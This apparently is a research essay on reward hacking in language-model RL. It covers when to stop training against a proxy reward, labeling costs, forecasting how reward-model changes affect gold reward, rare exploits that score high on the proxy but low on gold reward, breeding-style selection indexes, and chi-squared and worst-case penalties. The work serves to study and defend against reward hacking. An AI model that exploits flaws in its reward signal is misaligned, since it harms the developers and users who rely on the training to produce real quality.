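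The time to stop or retrain is checkpoint 4, because the slope has just dropped from 0.57 to 0.24. If it drops by as much again, each point of proxy reward over the next step will add an average of only about 0.07 points of gold reward. Stopping at checkpoint 4 keeps 98% of the largest gain this proxy can give. A developer who waited for gold reward to fall would continue to checkpoint 6.

### What the labels cost

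With 1,000 labeled outputs at checkpoint 4, five for each of 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would be about 0.17 to 0.31. With 100 labeled outputs it would be 0.02 to 0.45, too wide to guide a decision.

The gain is harder to measure than the slope. With 1,000 labels at each of checkpoints 4 and 5, the gold gain of 0.03 has a margin of error of 0.11, so the developer couldn't tell whether quality had risen or fallen. But from the same labels, the developer could tell that the slope at checkpoint 5 is negative, between −0.23 and −0.10.

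Labeling 1,000 outputs at the start and at each of six checkpoints takes 7,000 labels, or about 230 hours of work at two minutes each. Random errors in the ratings don't bias the slope, but they lower measured accuracy. If the errors were as large as the real differences in quality, the developer would need about twice as many labels at checkpoint 4 for the same precision.

Developers may be able to reuse some labels. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) estimate how a trait changes between two checkpoints using only outputs from the older one. They compute how many times more likely each output is under the newer policy, then take the covariance of that ratio with the trait. They tested this on a small Qwen model that learned arithmetic from prompts containing a suggested answer. The estimates closely matched direct measurements of how far wrong suggestions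 swayed the model.

Gold reward could be the trait. In the proxy A example, 1,000 labels from one checkpoint would be roughly as informative as 540 to 650 fresh labels at the next. But by checkpoint 4, 1,000 labels from the starting policy would be less informative than one fresh label, because the outputs that matter by then were too rare at the start.

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest measured gold reward also needs fresh labels to measure how good it is, because luck probably raised its score. In the self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied, 64 fresh test questions removed this bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points.

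### How well forecasts have worked

Wang and colleagues tested forecasts of what happens when a developer changes the reward model partway through training. They altered copies of a reward model so that each scored headers, list markers, closing summaries or lists of links higher or lower. They sampled 16 outputs from a partly trained policy for each of 200 prompts, then used a trait's covariance with the change in scores to forecast how that trait would respond. They fixed all forecasts before starting the 54 training runs, which began from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Two stronger reward models provided the gold reward.

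The forecasts ranked six changes to the reward model by their effect on gold reward over steps 20 to 30, and this ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the actual one. For the gap between proxy and gold reward, the correlation was 0.94, meaning only one neighboring pair was out of order. The researchers had excluded two other changes because these made many responses hit the length limit.

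By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap had become −0.77. The correlation also reversed with GRPO instead of RLOO. The covariance still explained 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length at that stage, so the forecast of the policy's style stayed accurate much longer than the forecast of its quality.

The cause of the reversal is uncertain. It may be the distance the policies moved from their start, because those that moved furthest tended to end with the largest gaps, and they moved furthest after the reward for headers was cut. In a later test of this explanation, policies again moved further after such a cut, but gold reward didn't fall with distance. After 400 steps, the covariance for formatting had doubled since the cut under a strong KL penalty and had changed sign under a weaker one.

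The reversal doesn't always happen. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model with three better ones, the forecasts gave the right direction for gold reward in all nine cases, and the ranking was still correct at step 200. Ordinary improvements to a reward model may be easier to forecast than deliberate changes to what it rewards.

Forecasting also took little compute. A 200-step run took about 14 GPU-hours, and all the sampling, scoring and reward-model training for the study took under 100 GPU-hours. But a program supplied the gold rewards, and people rating 3,200 outputs at two minutes each would need more than 100 hours.

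### Four predictions

If selection changes the correlation between proxy and gold reward, accuracy should predict gold reward less well as KL divergence grows. Wen and colleagues' gap between best-of-N and PPO supports this, as does the late reversal in Wang and colleagues' rankings. Other results point the other way. Wen and colleagues' gap almost vanished when the test used the policy's own answers. Wang and colleagues also applied their forecast to 13 earlier changes, such as length penalties, whose results they already knew. The forecast's correlation with the gap between proxy and gold reward rose from 0.91 at step 50 to 0.99 at step 150.

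A decisive experiment would train the same starting policy separately against many reward models and record gold reward at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats. If the correlations between accuracy and gold reward at two of these points were independent, about 55 reward models would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Using the same reward models at every point should reduce the number needed.

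**Accuracy on pairs of high-scoring outputs should predict the results of strong optimization better than average accuracy across all pairs.** The main support is Wen and colleagues' finding about the top of the ranking, but they sorted answers by gold reward, which a developer usually doesn't have. Harm-aware accuracy, which ignores some mistakes on low-scoring answers, clearly improved the prediction for only two of four policies. Researchers could test the claim by drawing 256 outputs per prompt, sorting them by proxy reward, and labeling pairs from different parts of the ranking. If the claim is right, the most predictive pairs should come from higher in the ranking as KL divergence grows.

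The theory also implies that **equally accurate reward models should give similar results at first and diverge under stronger optimization**. The divergence was dramatic for Lai and colleagues' two judges. It was milder in Wen and colleagues' best-of-N results, where gold reward hardly fell for some pairs of proxy and gold reward models but fell noticeably for others with similar accuracy. Differences in reward variance can also make equally accurate models diverge in the first epoch, so a fair test has to match the models on variance too. Researchers could use Wang and colleagues' planting method to give one of two matched copies a preference for a rare, harmful feature, then check whether gold reward is the same at 1 nat but different at 10.

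Fresh data from the current policy should make the forecasts accurate again, as retraining did for genomic predictions in hens. Wen and colleagues' tests on the policy's own answers didn't consistently improve prediction, but those answers came from the starting policy and were out of date once PPO had changed it. An experiment that would settle this is to forecast the next 50 steps at each checkpoint, once from the starting outputs and once from current outputs, and compare the errors. If the forecasts from current outputs are no better, changes in the correlation aren't the main problem.

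### Exploits too rare to sample

Measurements on starting data can't detect a mistake that the data don't contain. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the starting policy's outputs contains an exploit, and these outputs have a proxy reward 6 standard deviations above average and a gold reward 3 below. For all other outputs, the two rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7.

A test of 1,000 outputs has only a 1% chance of including the exploit. If none appears, the developer can rule out frequencies above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but that is 300 times the true frequency. Measuring the correlation more precisely wouldn't help either, because the exploit changes it by less than 0.001. The table compares a forecast from the starting correlation with the result of exponential reweighting, in standard deviations of gold reward:

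| KL (nats) | Outputs with the exploit | Forecast gold gain | Actual gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 1.3 | 2.6% | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| 3.2 | 18% | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| 7.4 | 59% | 2.69 | −1.05 |
| 10.3 | 88% | 3.18 | −2.39 |

A sample of 1,000 outputs from a checkpoint at 1.3 nats would contain about 26 exploits, enough to reveal the problem. A developer who checked only at the start and at 10 nats would discover the problem too late.

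Ordinary gradient training makes rare outputs more common at a slower rate. Shang and colleagues proved a limit on how far reward-model mistakes on such outputs can shift the policy's probabilities, but the limit loosens as training continues. The figures here assume rewards between −1 and 1 and, in their simplified model, feature vectors of length 1. Training time is the learning rate times the number of steps. For an exploit with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the proof guarantees a shift of at most 1 percentage point only up to time 0.69. For each additional 0.23 units of time, the exploit must be ten times rarer to keep the same guarantee. Training may stay safe for longer than the proof guarantees.

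Developers can also search for exploits before training, because proxy scores are much easier to get than gold labels. A sample of 300,000 outputs has a 95% chance of containing this exploit at least once. Ordinary outputs score 6 standard deviations above average only about once in a billion, so the exploit would almost certainly rank near the top. Labeling the 50 highest-scoring outputs should expose it. This search can't find an exploit that the starting policy never produces, such as a combination of habits that the policy learns separately during training.

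### Selection indexes

Breeders have long had a remedy for side effects they can measure: select on several traits at once. H. Fairfield Smith published the selection index for plants in 1936, and L. N. Hazel extended it to animals in 1943. The index is a weighted sum of an animal's measured traits, with weights

$$b = P^{-1} G\, a$$

P contains the variances and covariances of the measured traits, G contains those of the breeding values, and the vector a lists how much a unit of each trait is worth to the breeder. The formula gives more weight to a trait that is heritable, valuable or genetically correlated with other valuable traits.

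Suppose growth has a heritability of 0.4, fertility has a heritability of 0.1, and their genetic correlation is −0.4. The measured traits are uncorrelated, and the breeder values a standard deviation of fertility three times as much as one of growth. The formula gives weights of 0.16 for growth and 0.22 for fertility. In 1959, Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog added a restricted index, which makes as much progress as possible while holding chosen traits constant. Here it weights growth and fertility in the ratio 1 to 0.8. The table gives the expected change after one generation at a selection intensity of 1:

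| Selection on | Growth | Fertility | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | +0.40 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Smith-Hazel index | +0.17 | +0.03 | 0.27 |
| Restricted index | +0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |

The restricted index keeps about two-thirds of the growth and loses no fertility.

Extending this to reward models is an inference, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a reward model's score and an answer's length both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 within prompts. Subtracting 0.5 points per unit of length makes the combined reward uncorrelated with length, so the next small update shouldn't make answers longer. If gold reward has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and 0.1 with length, its correlation with the combined reward is 0.64, so controlling length also slightly improves the proxy.

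The index also helps explain what went wrong in the WAS-PO runs, where the format reward got a negative weight. If the rewards are themselves the goals and heritability plays no part, the Smith-Hazel formula returns the developer's chosen weights, however strongly the rewards correlate.

Fixed weights become outdated as the covariances change. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids this by setting a limit on a trait, such as average length, and raising the penalty whenever the policy exceeds it. This is like recalculating a restricted index after every update, though neither method protects unmeasured traits.

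### Training for the worst case

Another approach is meant to guard against unknown errors by assuming only that the proxy has some correlation r with gold reward under the starting policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan subtract a penalty based on chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence averages how many times more likely each output has become, then subtracts 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

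KL divergence and chi-squared divergence differ greatly for rare exploits. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages such an exploit far more than a KL penalty does.

In their language-model experiment, the starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94, with much less variation between runs. The chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL is small, and the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the gold reward, which a developer often can't see.

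Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy for the worst gold reward that is consistent with the correlation. If m is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in gold reward is

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

If each output's probability changes in exact proportion to how far its score is from average, χ² equals m² and the penalty disappears, leaving a guarantee of rm, the same as the covariance forecast. Any other movement away from the starting policy lowers the guarantee, because the unknown errors might lie in that direction.

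The guarantee is very cautious. With normally distributed rewards, exponential reweighting and a correlation of 0.7, it ends at about 0.6 nats, although gold reward would actually keep rising. In the language-model experiment, cautious training also produced a smaller gain in gold reward. Worst-case training raised it from 15.97 to 16.32, compared with 16.12 for an ensemble of reward models and 16.51 for the chi-squared method. However, the worst-case reward was higher with worst-case training, at −0.10 standard deviations, than with the chi-squared method, at −1.84.

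The method also needs a value for r, which Liu and colleagues suggest estimating from labeled outputs. If the measured correlation is 0.7, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.67 to 0.73 with 1,000 labels and 0.58 to 0.79 with 100. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues instead tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

This choice can matter a great deal. In a traffic simulation, Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. Only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy with a higher gold reward than the starting policy.
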